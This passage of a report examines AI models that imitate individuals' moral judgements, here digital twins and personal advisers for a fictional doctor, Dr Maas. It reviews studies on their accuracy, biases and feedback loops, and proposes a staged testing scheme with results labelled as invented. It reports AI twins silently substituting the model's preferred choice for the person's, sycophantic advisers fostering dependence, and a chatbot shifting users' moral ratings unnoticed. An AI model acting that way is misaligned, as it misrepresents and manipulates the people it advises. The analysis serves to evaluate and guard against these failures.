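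The copies matched 69 per cent of people's answers, and people matched 81 per cent of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives what Park and colleagues call normalised accuracy, here 0.85:

normalised accuracy = copy's match with the person / person's match with themselves

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that the 85 per cent figure does not mean the copies agreed with people 85 per cent of the time. The figure also covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, so it doesn't show whether a copy could fool someone who knows the person well.

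There is a good reason to divide. Nobody can fairly expect a copy to predict an answer that the person herself would not repeat. But a person's match with herself is not the best score a copy could get. Suppose Dr Maas answers the same yes-or-no question on many occasions and says yes 86 per cent of the time. A predictor that always says yes will be right 86 per cent of the time. Two of her own answers match only if both are yes or both are no:

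0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

The predictor's normalised accuracy is 0.86 / 0.76 = 1.13. It matches her answers more often than she does herself, but only because its own answers never vary. A copy with a score of exactly 1 would be right 76 per cent of the time, ten percentage points below what is possible, and one with a score of 0.85 would be right 65 per cent of the time, three-quarters of the best predictor's accuracy.

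Normalised accuracy also gives credit to a predictor that knows nothing about the person. In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised their paper, replaced normalised accuracy with raw accuracy as the main result, and repeated the work with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. They left out 27 questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words. They also fixed scoring errors that had raised the original copies' correlation with people's survey answers from 0.61 to 0.74. The table gives the new results for the remaining 150 questions.

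| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched (%) |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Age, sex, race and politics | 60.4 |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3 |
| The interview | 69.4 |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Giving everyone the most common answer would produce a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. The best-informed copies closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency with their own answers. A predictor could probably also exceed that consistency, which was 79.5 per cent. If people's answers vary independently between occasions, the best possible predictor would score between 80 and 89 per cent, depending on how evenly the inconsistency is spread across the questions.

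Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Predicting the average person

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built language-model copies of individuals, called digital twins, from a dataset of more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. Across 17 tasks, six language models were between 68 and 72 per cent accurate. But the correlations between twins and people on single questions were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

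Accuracy depends on how close a twin's answer is to the person's. Correlation across people depends on whether the twins of people who give higher answers also give higher answers. Suppose five doctors rate how acceptable it would be to withdraw treatment from a patient, on a scale from 0 to 10, and answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. One set of twins answers 5 for every doctor. These twins are wrong by 1.2 points on average, or 12 per cent of the scale, so their accuracy is 88 per cent, although they don't distinguish between the doctors. A second set answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which is 2 points too high for each doctor. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, but its correlation with the doctors' answers is 1, the maximum.

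Dr Maas should be wary of both sets. The first would present the average opinion as hers. The second would correctly rank her as stricter than a colleague but would misstate her view unless someone corrected for the two extra points. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) therefore reports both measures. It also reports the ratio of the spread in the twins' answers to the spread in the people's answers, which shows whether the twins are too alike.

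Accuracy and correlation give very different pictures in practice. The twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* had an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is perfect, but random answers scored 0.629. With a person's full data, the twins were not significantly more accurate than with demographic details alone. The average correlation between their answers and people's answers was about 0.2, so on a typical question the twins accounted for roughly 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation between people.

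Correlating one person's answers to many questions with their twin's answers can overstate how closely the twin copies that person. The correlation will usually be high because some questions get high answers from nearly everyone, so a copy of the average person would also correlate well. Zhang and Ma found medium to large correlations of this kind for the same twins that did poorly on single questions.

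The twins' predictions also tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models infer personality from people's writing. For people with unusually high or low scores, many of the models gave estimates close to the population average or to their own default. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only to a limited extent.

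A personal adviser that drifts towards the average poses a different danger from entrenchment. It will tend to be most wrong where its user's views are unusual, which is where personal advice should differ from general advice. If Dr Maas gives age far less weight than most doctors do, the adviser may tell her that she has always cared about it.

Rich data can reduce this drift. Park and colleagues compared their copies with a generic copy, a model given no information about any person. Copies given only demographic details gave the same answer as the generic copy 75 per cent of the time and the same answer as the real person 61 per cent of the time. Copies given the interview and survey answers matched the generic copy 64 per cent of the time and the real person 73 per cent of the time. These copies therefore captured something specific to the person, at least about survey attitudes.

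### Better models and better records

Newer models copy people somewhat better. Park and colleagues gave the same prompt and the same 50 interviews to a series of OpenAI models. Accuracy rose by five percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched 70 per cent of answers, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The 50 people matched 80 per cent of their own answers when asked again. In a separate check with 64 participants, Opus 5.5 scored about 72 per cent at both medium and maximum reasoning effort.

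The models probably lack information about the person rather than intelligence. The interviews explicitly contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For the other half, the models had little to use except what people in general tend to think.

More training on people's answers helps a little. A smaller model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on the participants' interviews and answers matched 75 per cent. Decision trees, a much older method, reached 73 per cent from survey answers and personality questionnaires, about the same as the best Opus 5.5 copies. But the trees were trained on about 840 other people's answers to each question. Dr Maas could use that method for a standard question about life support, but not for a dilemma that nobody else has answered.

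The relevance of a record seems to matter more than its length. When Park and colleagues removed four-fifths of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. In Zhang and Ma's study, twins predicted personality almost as well from the most relevant earlier answers as from everything available. A copy of Dr Maas would therefore probably reflect her practice better if it were built from fifty of her decisions about life support, with reasons, than from ten years of her email, although neither study tested this.

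Adding dates may not be enough to make a copy follow changes in its user. Zhang and Ma also built twins of people who had answered surveys repeatedly during the covid pandemic. They gave the twins the date and a description of events at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but it hardly changed how well they predicted people's answers. iSAGE is meant to track its user's values through a dated record, so it would need to make better use of dates than these twins did.

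Copies are also much more consistent than the people they copy. When Park and colleagues ran the Opus 5.5 interview copies twice, the copies gave the same survey answer 96 per cent of the time, while the people themselves repeated 80 per cent of their answers after two weeks. If Dr Maas asks her copy about a patient three times and gets the same verdict each time, this shows that the copy is consistent, not that her own view is settled. The copy may also be consistently wrong, since these copies matched people's actual answers only 69 per cent of the time.

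### Closer to moral judgement

The kidney study that put 20 of a person's decisions into a prompt is a more direct test of predicting moral decisions than studies of survey attitudes are. In that study, language models from 2024 and 2025 did worse than a small neural network. Other digital twin studies include a few tasks with moral content, with mostly poor results.

One of Zhang and Ma's tasks tests omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse the vaccine in one scenario, but twins built on five models refused between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time. If 45 people in a hundred refuse and only nine of the hundred twins do, at least 36 people have a twin that makes the opposite choice. Refusing may well be a mistake, but a twin that accepts for someone who would refuse replaces that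 person's judgement with one the model rates as more reasonable, without disclosing the change.

Park and colleagues' participants also played economic games for real money. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to somebody else. The copies had to predict who would give more. The interview copies' predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with people's actual gifts, compared with 0.45 between people's own choices two weeks apart. Over all five games, the averages were 0.11 and 0.44. None of the copies predicted people's choices more closely than simply assuming that everyone would do what the average participant did.

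Interviews and survey answers had helped predict attitudes, but they did not make the predictions for the games more accurate. The copies were also readier than people to choose the option that earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

Participants also took part in an experiment on how someone's apparent intentions affect judgements of the harm they cause. Intent had an effect of 0.41 standard deviations on people's judgements. The effect was 0.81 for copies given interviews and survey answers, and 2.52 for copies given only demographic details. These are group results, so they don't show which individuals the model got wrong, but they suggest copies may apply a moral distinction more sharply than the people they represent. A copy of Dr Maas might make a bigger distinction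 than she does between harm a colleague caused carelessly and harm caused deliberately.

### How the model's own leanings enter the copy

Where the person's record doesn't settle a question, the copy's answer can reflect the underlying model's moral biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more than the participants did, even when acting would help more people.

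They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. If Dr Maas asked a copy with this bias "Should we withdraw treatment?", it might say no, and it might contradict itself by also saying no to "Should we continue treatment?" People did not show this bias, so a copy that does is not reproducing a quirk of its user. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found both biases again when they reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from an online forum.

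These results seem to conflict with the vaccine task, in which the twins showed less omission bias than people. The models and tasks differed, and a model may have learned a firm view on vaccines that it doesn't have on assisted suicide or whistleblowing. Making every answer slightly more favourable to action would not correct the twins, because how far they differ from people, and in which direction, depends on the subject.

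Cheung, Maier and Lieder traced the biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text showed neither bias, nor did a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed both strongly. Developers of a personal adviser might therefore do better to start from a model without chatbot training, though such a model is harder to talk to and may have other leanings. The models in the study are at least two years old, and newer ones may differ. But a more recent group of models preferred to allocate kidneys at random when most people did not, so newer models' defaults can still differ from people's views.

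If the copy writes in Dr Maas's style and mentions her past cases, the model's default towards inaction will look like her own caution. She might even believe she has learned something about herself.

A person's record can also influence the copy's answers to unrelated questions. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked language models to act as invented characters facing a moral choice. In one case, Alex has received a credit of €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt first describes an unrelated good, bad or neutral deed from Alex's past. Across 1,080 combinations of histories and choices, the earlier deed systematically shifted the models' decisions, and the size of the shift depended on how good or bad the deed was.

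La Cava and Tagarelli also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponded to the character's moral history. They could push a model's choices in either direction by adding this pattern or its reverse while the model ran, and this moved the choices further than changing the history in the prompt did. A company that runs personal advisers could in principle do the same without changing the user's record of past decisions, so she couldn't detect it by checking that record.

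A copy can be right to shift its predictions because of an unrelated deed. Psychologists have found that people sometimes stay consistent with their past conduct, sometimes treat a good deed as permission for a selfish one, and sometimes try to make up for a bad one. To predict Dr Maas's judgements, a copy would have to reflect which of these she tends to do, and an experiment with invented characters can't test that. Suppose her diary records that she once left a restaurant without paying. The copy might predict that she would be less than frank with a family about a medication error. If she was so ashamed that she has been scrupulous ever since, she would do the opposite, and she couldn't tell from the advice that the restaurant bill had affected it.

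## How advice from one's own record changes later decisions

Even a model that copied Dr Maas perfectly could change how she decides. Once she has seen its prediction, her next decision is partly a response to it. When the hospital adds that decision to her record, the model starts to learn from decisions it has influenced.

### How a small bias can grow

Suppose Dr Maas continues treatment for 55 per cent of one group of patients and 45 per cent of another, in cases that are otherwise identical. An adviser that always recommends her more frequent choice will recommend continuing for everyone in the first group and stopping for everyone in the second. If she follows it in half of the cases and decides as usual in the rest, she will continue treatment at these rates:

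First group: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 55) = 77.5 per cent

Second group: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 45) = 22.5 per cent

The gap between the groups has grown from 10 percentage points to 55, even though every recommendation matched what she usually did. If these rates become her new habit and the hospital retrains the model on them, the rates in the next round will be 88.75 and 11.25 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the model can tell the groups apart, directly or through a related feature, and that Dr Maas follows its advice equally often for both. The second assumption may not hold. A hiring experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, found signs that people relied too much on biased recommendations and followed them selectively. If Dr Maas followed only the advice to stop, her rates would be 55 and 22.5 per cent.

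The most important assumption is that her unaided habit shifts to the rates she reached with the adviser's help. If it stays at 55 and 45 per cent, her rates with the adviser stay at 77.5 and 22.5 however often the hospital retrains the model, because retraining doesn't change which choice is more common. She would also return to 55 and 45 as soon as she stopped using the adviser.

Suppose an adviser reports a 55 per cent chance that a person would choose to continue, instead of recommending a choice. This does no harm if she responds in proportion, as though she sometimes drew lots with a 55 per cent chance of continuing. But her decisions then vary as much as before, so the adviser hasn't made her more consistent. If she treats any figure above 50 per cent as a yes, the bias grows exactly as it did with recommendations.

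The table shows the percentage of patients in each group whose treatment she continues. The last row shows what happens if she starts with the same 10-point gap but continues treatment for most patients in both groups.

| Assumptions | Start | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends her usual choice, her habit follows | 55 and 45 | 77.5 and 22.5 | 88.75 and 11.25 |
| Adviser recommends her usual choice, her habit stays fixed | 55 and 45 | 77.5 and 22.5 | 77.5 and 22.5 |
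| Adviser reports probabilities, she responds in proportion | 55 and 45 | 55 and 45 | 55 and 45 |
| Adviser recommends her usual choice, her habit follows | 85 and 75 | 92.5 and 87.5 | 96.25 and 93.75 |

In the last row the adviser recommends continuing for everyone, and the gap shrinks. Greater consistency therefore enlarges this kind of bias only when her two habits fall on opposite sides of 50 per cent. That may not be common, since participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues gave their usual answer to a controversial kidney pair 82 to 90 per cent of the time on average, far from an even split. But a doctor is most likely to ask for advice in the cases where she is evenly split.

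An adviser could even create a bias where none existed. Suppose Dr Maas treats both groups alike, continuing for half of each, and her record holds 21 cases from each group. In each group, one choice will be more common by chance, and there is a 50% chance that this choice will differ between the groups. If it does, the adviser would recommend treating the groups differently.

Real models can behave much like the one in this example. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave "sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

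The researchers then trained the network on correct answers with a bias of three percentage points towards "sad" added, and the network's own bias stayed at three points. When they added the same bias to random answers, the network classified every set as sad. A model can therefore exaggerate a bias most when the answers it learned from are least consistent, which for Dr Maas would be the answers on hard cases.

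### Experiments on advice and moral judgement

In an early test from the programme behind the kidney surveys, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people a random statement about their own values, presented as coming from an AI. In the first of three studies, 91 people made ten choices between a patient with more years to live and a patient with more dependants. They then read that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependants and judged the same ten pairs again, but their choices hardly changed.

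In the second study, 322 people rated general statements about kidney allocation, and most received the feedback before choosing between any patients. People who got no feedback favoured the patient with more years to live in 45 per cent of pairs, compared with 56 per cent among those who read that they put life expectancy first. This difference was just short of statistical significance. Feedback about dependants had no clear effect.

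The third study, with 369 people, compared feedback attributed to AI with feedback attributed to "expert psychologists". For feedback about life expectancy, the figure was 60 per cent when the feedback was attributed to psychologists and 45 per cent when it was attributed to AI, compared with 40 per cent with no feedback. Only the result for psychologists was statistically significant.

The first study found no effect, and it is the closest to using a personal adviser because people received the feedback after making choices of their own. Chan and colleagues suggest that people settled on a rule while making their ten choices, which made them harder to sway. If so, a doctor with twelve years of practice might be even harder to sway. But a single sentence about someone's values is weak advice, and it didn't recommend anything for a particular patient.

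Conversation seems to have more influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued against their rating, urging leniency if it was above 5 and strictness if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

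The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the chatbot urged strictness, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it urged leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four acts barely changed. Participants found both kinds of conversation about equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the persuasion.

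The shift could have happened without the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where ratings that are extreme partly by chance tend to drift anyway. The four comparison acts had both high and low ratings, so the same drift could have cancelled out in their average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out. Still, the result for strictness comes from only 26 people, and the effect on how much punishment people wanted was small and inconsistent, so "moral values" is a broad name for what changed. Unlike this chatbot, a personal adviser would usually repeat its user's view rather than argue against it.

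In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) tested how people act after learning a prediction about themselves. Their 566 participants played a game for small sums of money. An investor could hand over ten units, which became 30, and the participant decided how many to return. Participants who heard no prediction returned 12.15 units on average. Others learned that an algorithm had predicted whether they would return more than ten units, and that the investor had seen the prediction. They returned an average of 13.45 when the prediction was more than ten and 9.13 when it was ten or less.

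When participants knew that the investor had not seen the prediction, which is closer to private advice, the averages were 13.22 and 10.45. Each participant named an amount for both possible predictions before learning the real one, so the algorithm's accuracy can't explain the difference between the two amounts. But naming two amounts may have encouraged participants to make them differ, and the algorithm worked from a questionnaire, not from past decisions. Even so, the result suggests one way an adviser could do harm. A prediction that Dr Maas will stop treatment early may make stopping early feel acceptable.

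### When people see a model of their own ratings

No published experiment appears to have shown people a model of their own moral judgements and then followed their later decisions. The closest is *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), in which people rated drivers or rental listings. They saw relevant details, such as star ratings, along with a photograph or name that revealed something irrelevant, such as race or age. Participants then saw either a summary of their own ratings or the ratings of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and judged how far the irrelevant feature had influenced the ratings they were shown.

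Participants saw more bias in the algorithm than in themselves, even when the two sets of ratings were identical. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, an account by one of the researchers, explains that people check their own decisions for conscious prejudice and don't find any, but can judge an algorithm only by the pattern of its results. In the last of the nine experiments, participants could correct the ratings, and they removed more of the bias when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm.

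This is encouraging for a personal adviser meant to show people their own patterns of judgement. Dr Maas may recognise in the model a readiness to give up on drug users that she would explain away in her own files. But the researchers told participants which feature to look for, and an adviser may not know which one to point out. Participants also tended to blame the algorithm for the bias, so Dr Maas could correct the model, feel that she had dealt with the problem, and go on deciding as before.

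### Routes to entrenchment

An adviser that shares Dr Maas's values and writes as she does might win her trust too easily. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a research review, warns that an adviser designed to suit a person's preferences may become an echo chamber. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which AI that flattered and agreed with people made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. It also made them trust and depend on the AI more.

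People don't always trust a chatbot more when it knows them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people discussed their personal relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. After the first session, those with a personalised chatbot reported taking less of its advice than those with an ordinary one, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous for the chatbot to know them already.

People may also want something other than agreement. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people three advisers built from their answers to a values questionnaire. When choosing which one to consult about everyday dilemmas, people most often picked the adviser that used their own values to argue for the decision those values seemed to oppose (40 per cent of choices). The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking, so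 some of these "opposing" recommendations may have been what the person wanted to hear. Still, the finding suggests that an adviser could usefully draw on Dr Maas's own values to argue against her usual choice.

Retraining on advised decisions is a more mechanical route to entrenchment, and its effect is stronger if the advice also changes what she decides unaided. Glickman and Sharot tested whether advice can have this influence by having new participants work with the network that had learned to answer "sad" too often. Participants answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the network and 61 per cent of the time in the last block of trials with it. They gave their own answer in each trial before seeing the network's, so they had picked up its bias rather than copied its answers.

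The same did not happen when the answers came from other people. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network but only 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. In another experiment, people judging the direction of moving dots underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. Glickman and Sharot tested snap perceptual judgements and used different people at each stage, so their experiments show that each step in the process can happen, but not that one person's bias grows through a model of herself.

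The argument that people lose practice in judging is plausible but less well supported. It relies largely on comparisons such as the one Landes and colleagues drew with drivers who follow navigation apps, and none of these experiments measured whether people became worse at judging alone. *Tailored to you* reports a related change, which is that after five days of advice from AI, people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. If Dr Maas consulted colleagues less, she would lose one of her few ways of discovering that her habits are unusual.

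People may also treat a past choice as a commitment. Chan and colleagues cite research in which people received false reports of their own political opinions, and their opinions then shifted towards those reports. The shift lasted longer if they had explained the position they had supposedly taken. An adviser that tells Dr Maas she has always given great weight to age, and then asks her why, may therefore give her a conviction she did not already hold.

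This mistake is easy to make because her record doesn't show which of her choices she would defend. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) describes the same mistake in algorithms trained on behaviour, which treat what people do as what they would endorse. The problem is worse for hurried decisions because, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, algorithms inherit more bias when they learn from more automatic behaviour. That is a reason to leave out the decisions Dr Maas made at four in the morning, or at least to mark them.

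### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Asking Dr Maas for her judgement before showing her the prediction makes her think about the patient first, and records what she would have done without that day's advice. But people in the experiment with faces also judged first, and they still absorbed the network's bias. If she changed her mind in a third of disagreements, as they did, her rates of 55 and 45 per cent would become 70 and 30. That is better than 77.5 and 22.5, but the gap would still quadruple, from 10 percentage points to 40.

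Her first judgements would also give the hospital better training data than her final ones. Excluding advised decisions altogether would go further, by keeping the model's own recommendations out of the evidence of her views, but it would leave a smaller record. If she makes 100 relevant decisions a year and takes a random fifth of them without advice, the hospital will need five years to collect 100 new cases. Random selection matters because if she skipped the adviser only in easy cases, the model would get no new data on hard ones.

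Neither method removes influence that has already changed her habits. The participants who answered "sad" 61 per cent of the time were giving their own first answers, and a model trained on those answers would also lean towards "sad". Only the decisions she made before she began using the adviser are free of its influence. The hospital could keep these as a fixed benchmark and tell her when her unaided decisions move away from them. She would then have to say whether she had learned something or drifted.

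Letting old decisions expire keeps the adviser from holding her to a view she gave up years ago, but it works against that benchmark because it can discard the only decisions that advice never influenced. Suppose she sees equal numbers of patients before and after the adviser arrives, and her rates move from 55 and 45 per cent to 77.5 and 22.5. A record covering both periods shows 66.25 and 33.75 per cent. If the earlier period expires, the record shows 77.5 and 22.5, and the adviser will report a much stronger habit than she began with. A better rule might be to keep old cases but ask her to judge them again after a few years, without showing her the original decisions.

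If Dr Maas finds that a feature has influenced her decisions and rejects that influence, the modeller can remove it. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* argues generally for hiding such features, whether in the training data, the list of features a model uses or its rules. Deleting drug use from the form would leave part of the bias in the weight for liver disease. It is safer to keep drug use on the form while fitting the model, so that the weight for drug use absorbs the bias, and then to enter the same value for every patient when the model gives advice. This works only if the files record drug use reliably and the formula can represent the bias.

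Equalising the feature still leaves a moral choice. In the worked example, if the adviser treats everyone like the first group, where she continued in 55 per cent of cases, it will recommend continuing for all. If it treats everyone like the second group, it will recommend stopping for all. Both policies are free of the bias, and which one is right can't be determined from her record.

Showing her pairs of conflicting past cases raises that question directly. She might see that she continued treatment for one patient but not for another who had the same prospects and used drugs. Researchers have tested this kind of comparison, though not with people's own past decisions about patients. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) used two versions of a well-known dilemma about a runaway train that will kill five people. Most people would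 divert the train onto a track where it kills one person, but would not drop someone in front of it.

When participants considered both versions together, they tended to judge them alike, with some accepting both acts and others rejecting both. Many philosophers would call the original answers defensible, because the death is a side effect in one case and a means in the other. Seeing a pair can therefore make people more consistent by leading them to drop a distinction that mattered. Dr Maas should be able to answer that the two patients differ and add the difference to the form.

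Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, tested the effect of reviewing judgements in pairs, using a task with right answers. Their 643 participants estimated the prices of 30 New York flats and then reviewed their estimates. Some reviewed pairs of flats that they had ranked differently from most people. Their estimates became more accurate and more alike than those of people who reviewed the flats one at a time. Telling them that they had disagreed with the majority made no significant difference, so the comparison itself seems to have prompted the corrections. An adviser for Dr Maas would instead look for conflicts within her own record, and her revised judgements could not be checked against a known answer such as a sale price.

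The way an adviser presents a pair of cases can also influence the answer. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 people that changing the way a question was asked could reverse which of two acts seemed worse. Dr Maas could judge the two patients together one day and separately some weeks later. If her verdicts differ, the adviser should not treat the side-by-side answer as her real view just because it is more consistent.

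## How a personal moral adviser should be tested

A person's answer can depend on how the question is asked, so no single comparison can show that an adviser represents her well. Most of the systems in this table were tested with only one kind of comparison, and two were tested with none.

| Case | Whose judgements | Record | Scored against | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of clinical psychologists | 29 psychologists, one model each | Ratings of 861 test profiles | Hospital diagnoses | Whether copying helps where no right answer is available |
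| Kidney surveys | Members of the public, one model each | Choices between invented patients | The same person's held-out choices | Whether people would stand by those choices, and why they made them |
| Dutch aid for premature babies | A panel of specialists | Answers to 35 invented cases | 40 real decisions in one hospital | Whether the decisions were right, and how the aid would change them |
| Copies built from interviews | 1,052 American adults | Two-hour interviews and survey answers | Later survey answers and games | Whether the copies match people's moral decisions in their own lives |
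| Exemplary clinicians (proposal) | Clinicians thought to judge well | Their conduct | Nothing yet | How to choose the clinicians |
| iSAGE (proposal) | One user | Writings and behaviour | Nothing yet | Whether it would work at all |

Researchers have begun to publish broader testing frameworks. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* scores a general adviser on consistency, reasons, procedure and fit with ethical norms, using 500 runs of each of four versions. However, the system's own language models gave the scores, so the scores would not reveal any blind spot those models share with the adviser. The paper leaves testing with users to future work.

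A fuller test of a personal adviser would have seven stages, starting with those that put no patient at risk. Suppose Dr Maas's hospital has built an adviser from her decisions to withdraw or continue treatment for 300 invented patients. The results below are also invented.

### Stages 1 and 2: predicting her verdicts

Dr Maas judges 200 held-out cases, then judges them again a month later. The adviser correctly predicts 168 of her first answers (84 per cent), and a model of her colleagues correctly predicts 152 (76 per cent). In the second round, she repeats 172 of her first answers (86 per cent).

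Comparing the adviser with the colleagues' model tests whether it has learned anything about this doctor in particular or only what doctors in general think. Her own repeatability indicates how predictable her answers are. The hospital should report all three figures separately instead of dividing the adviser's accuracy by her repeatability, because the resulting normalised accuracy can make an adviser look better than it is. If her answers vary independently between occasions, the best possible predictor would score between 86 and 92 per cent, so the adviser's 84 per cent is a good result and it passes.

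The second stage uses only the 48 cases that the colleagues' model got wrong, where Dr Maas departed from the verdict expected of her colleagues. An adviser that only copied the average doctor could score 76 per cent overall and still get none of these right. Her adviser predicts 32 of the 48. Some of her unusual verdicts were probably slips, so the hospital also tests the adviser on the 38 that she repeated a month later. It predicts 30 of these, or 79 per cent, so it has clearly learned something particular to her.

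### Stage 3: changing a feature that should not count

Dr Maas says that a history of drug use should make no difference if the prognosis and the patient's wishes are the same. The hospital writes 100 patient cases, then copies each one and adds only a history of drug use. In 18 pairs, the adviser recommends continuing treatment for the original patient and withdrawing it for the patient with a history of drug use. It never does the reverse. The hospital had decided beforehand to accept at most two such differences, so the adviser fails the test.

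The adviser passed the first stage partly because of this bias. Suppose 20 of the 200 held-out patients used drugs. Removing the influence of drug use would change the recommendation for about four of them. If the adviser had predicted Dr Maas's judgement correctly in all four cases, this change would lower its accuracy from 84 to 82 per cent. The bias therefore has little effect on the prediction score, and correcting it makes the score slightly worse.

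She should judge the pairs too, seeing the two versions weeks apart and mixed in with other cases. Suppose she withdraws only for the drug user in 23 pairs and only for the other patient in seven. Random inconsistency would produce differences in both directions about equally often, so the excess of 16 suggests that the adviser learned the bias from her. If there were no excess, the hospital would look for the cause in the software.

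An adviser whose form has no entry for drug use would pass this stage automatically, even if its weight for liver disease contained the bias. Testers should therefore also vary liver disease in cases where she considers it irrelevant.

If an adviser is built on a language model, the order in which the prompt describes two patients also should not affect its judgement. When Dickerson and colleagues swapped the descriptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in five of 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. But a consistent adviser can still judge badly, so testing consistency alone is not enough. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that its developers had rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments. It became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the material, but it also accepted users' framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals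 of fables.

### Stages 4 and 5: considered judgements and reasons

So far the hospital has compared the adviser's predictions with Dr Maas's quick answers. For the fourth stage, it picks 40 held-out cases at random and gives her fuller notes, plenty of time and a colleague who argues against her first verdict. She doesn't see the adviser's predictions. Her considered judgements are the nearest substitute in ethics for Goldberg's diagnoses, because the hospital can score both her quick answers and the adviser's predictions against them.

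She keeps her first verdict in 30 cases and changes it in ten. The adviser matched 34 of the 40 first verdicts, including eight of the ten she changed, so it matches only 28 of her considered judgements (70 per cent). Her own first verdicts match 30 (75 per cent). Forty cases are too few to prove that the adviser is less accurate than her first verdicts, but it shows no sign of the advantage that Goldberg's models had. An adviser that did match her considered judgements more often than her first verdicts do would have a good claim to be useful.

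This comparison can also mislead, because a persuasive colleague can talk someone out of a good judgement. The hospital should ask her again some weeks later, without the colleague, and keep only the verdicts she still holds.

To test the adviser's reasons, the hospital could borrow from *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which breaks moral reasoning into steps. One step derives a specific rule from an abstract value, and another applies the rule to an action. Human raters score the first step from 1 (flawed) to 4 (convincing), or mark the value as irrelevant to the case. Here the value might be respect for a patient's wishes, the rule might be that doctors should not continue treatment he would have refused, and the action might be withdrawing the ventilator.

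Only Dr Maas can say whether that reasoning is hers, though outside raters can judge whether it holds together. So she writes down her reasons for each of the 40 considered judgements. For each one, she then sees four unlabelled explanations for the same verdict, one from her adviser and three from models of colleagues, and picks the closest to her own. She would pick her adviser's about ten times by chance. If she picks it 22 times, the adviser has captured part of her outlook.

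An explanation that the user recognises as her own reasoning may still not describe how the software reached its recommendation. If the adviser cites the family's view as its main reason, testers can reverse that view and see whether the recommendation, or at least the percentage, changes. If neither changes, the adviser's recommendations may have been right so far, but nobody can rely on its explanations to predict when it will go wrong.

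### Stage 6: declining to answer

The hospital tests the adviser on 50 ordinary patients mixed with 50 who are unlike any in Dr Maas's record, such as pregnant women or people on a treatment she has never used. The unfamiliar cases are there to catch false confidence like that of the Dutch aid in the case of the baby with sepsis. The hospital also counts needless refusals, because an adviser could avoid every error by never answering.

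Her adviser also fails this stage. It declines to answer for five of the ordinary patients, which is tolerable, but for only 15 of the unfamiliar ones. She later judges the other 35 unfamiliar patients herself. The adviser predicted 21 of these judgements correctly (60 per cent), but its average confidence was 85 per cent.

The cases that Dr Maas answered differently a month apart can be used to test whether the adviser also abstains when she is torn. Dickerson and colleagues recommend showing several plausible options, each with a realistic frequency, and keeping a log of abstentions that people can review. The hospital could also use this log to see which patients are missing from the record.

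### Stage 7: a randomised trial

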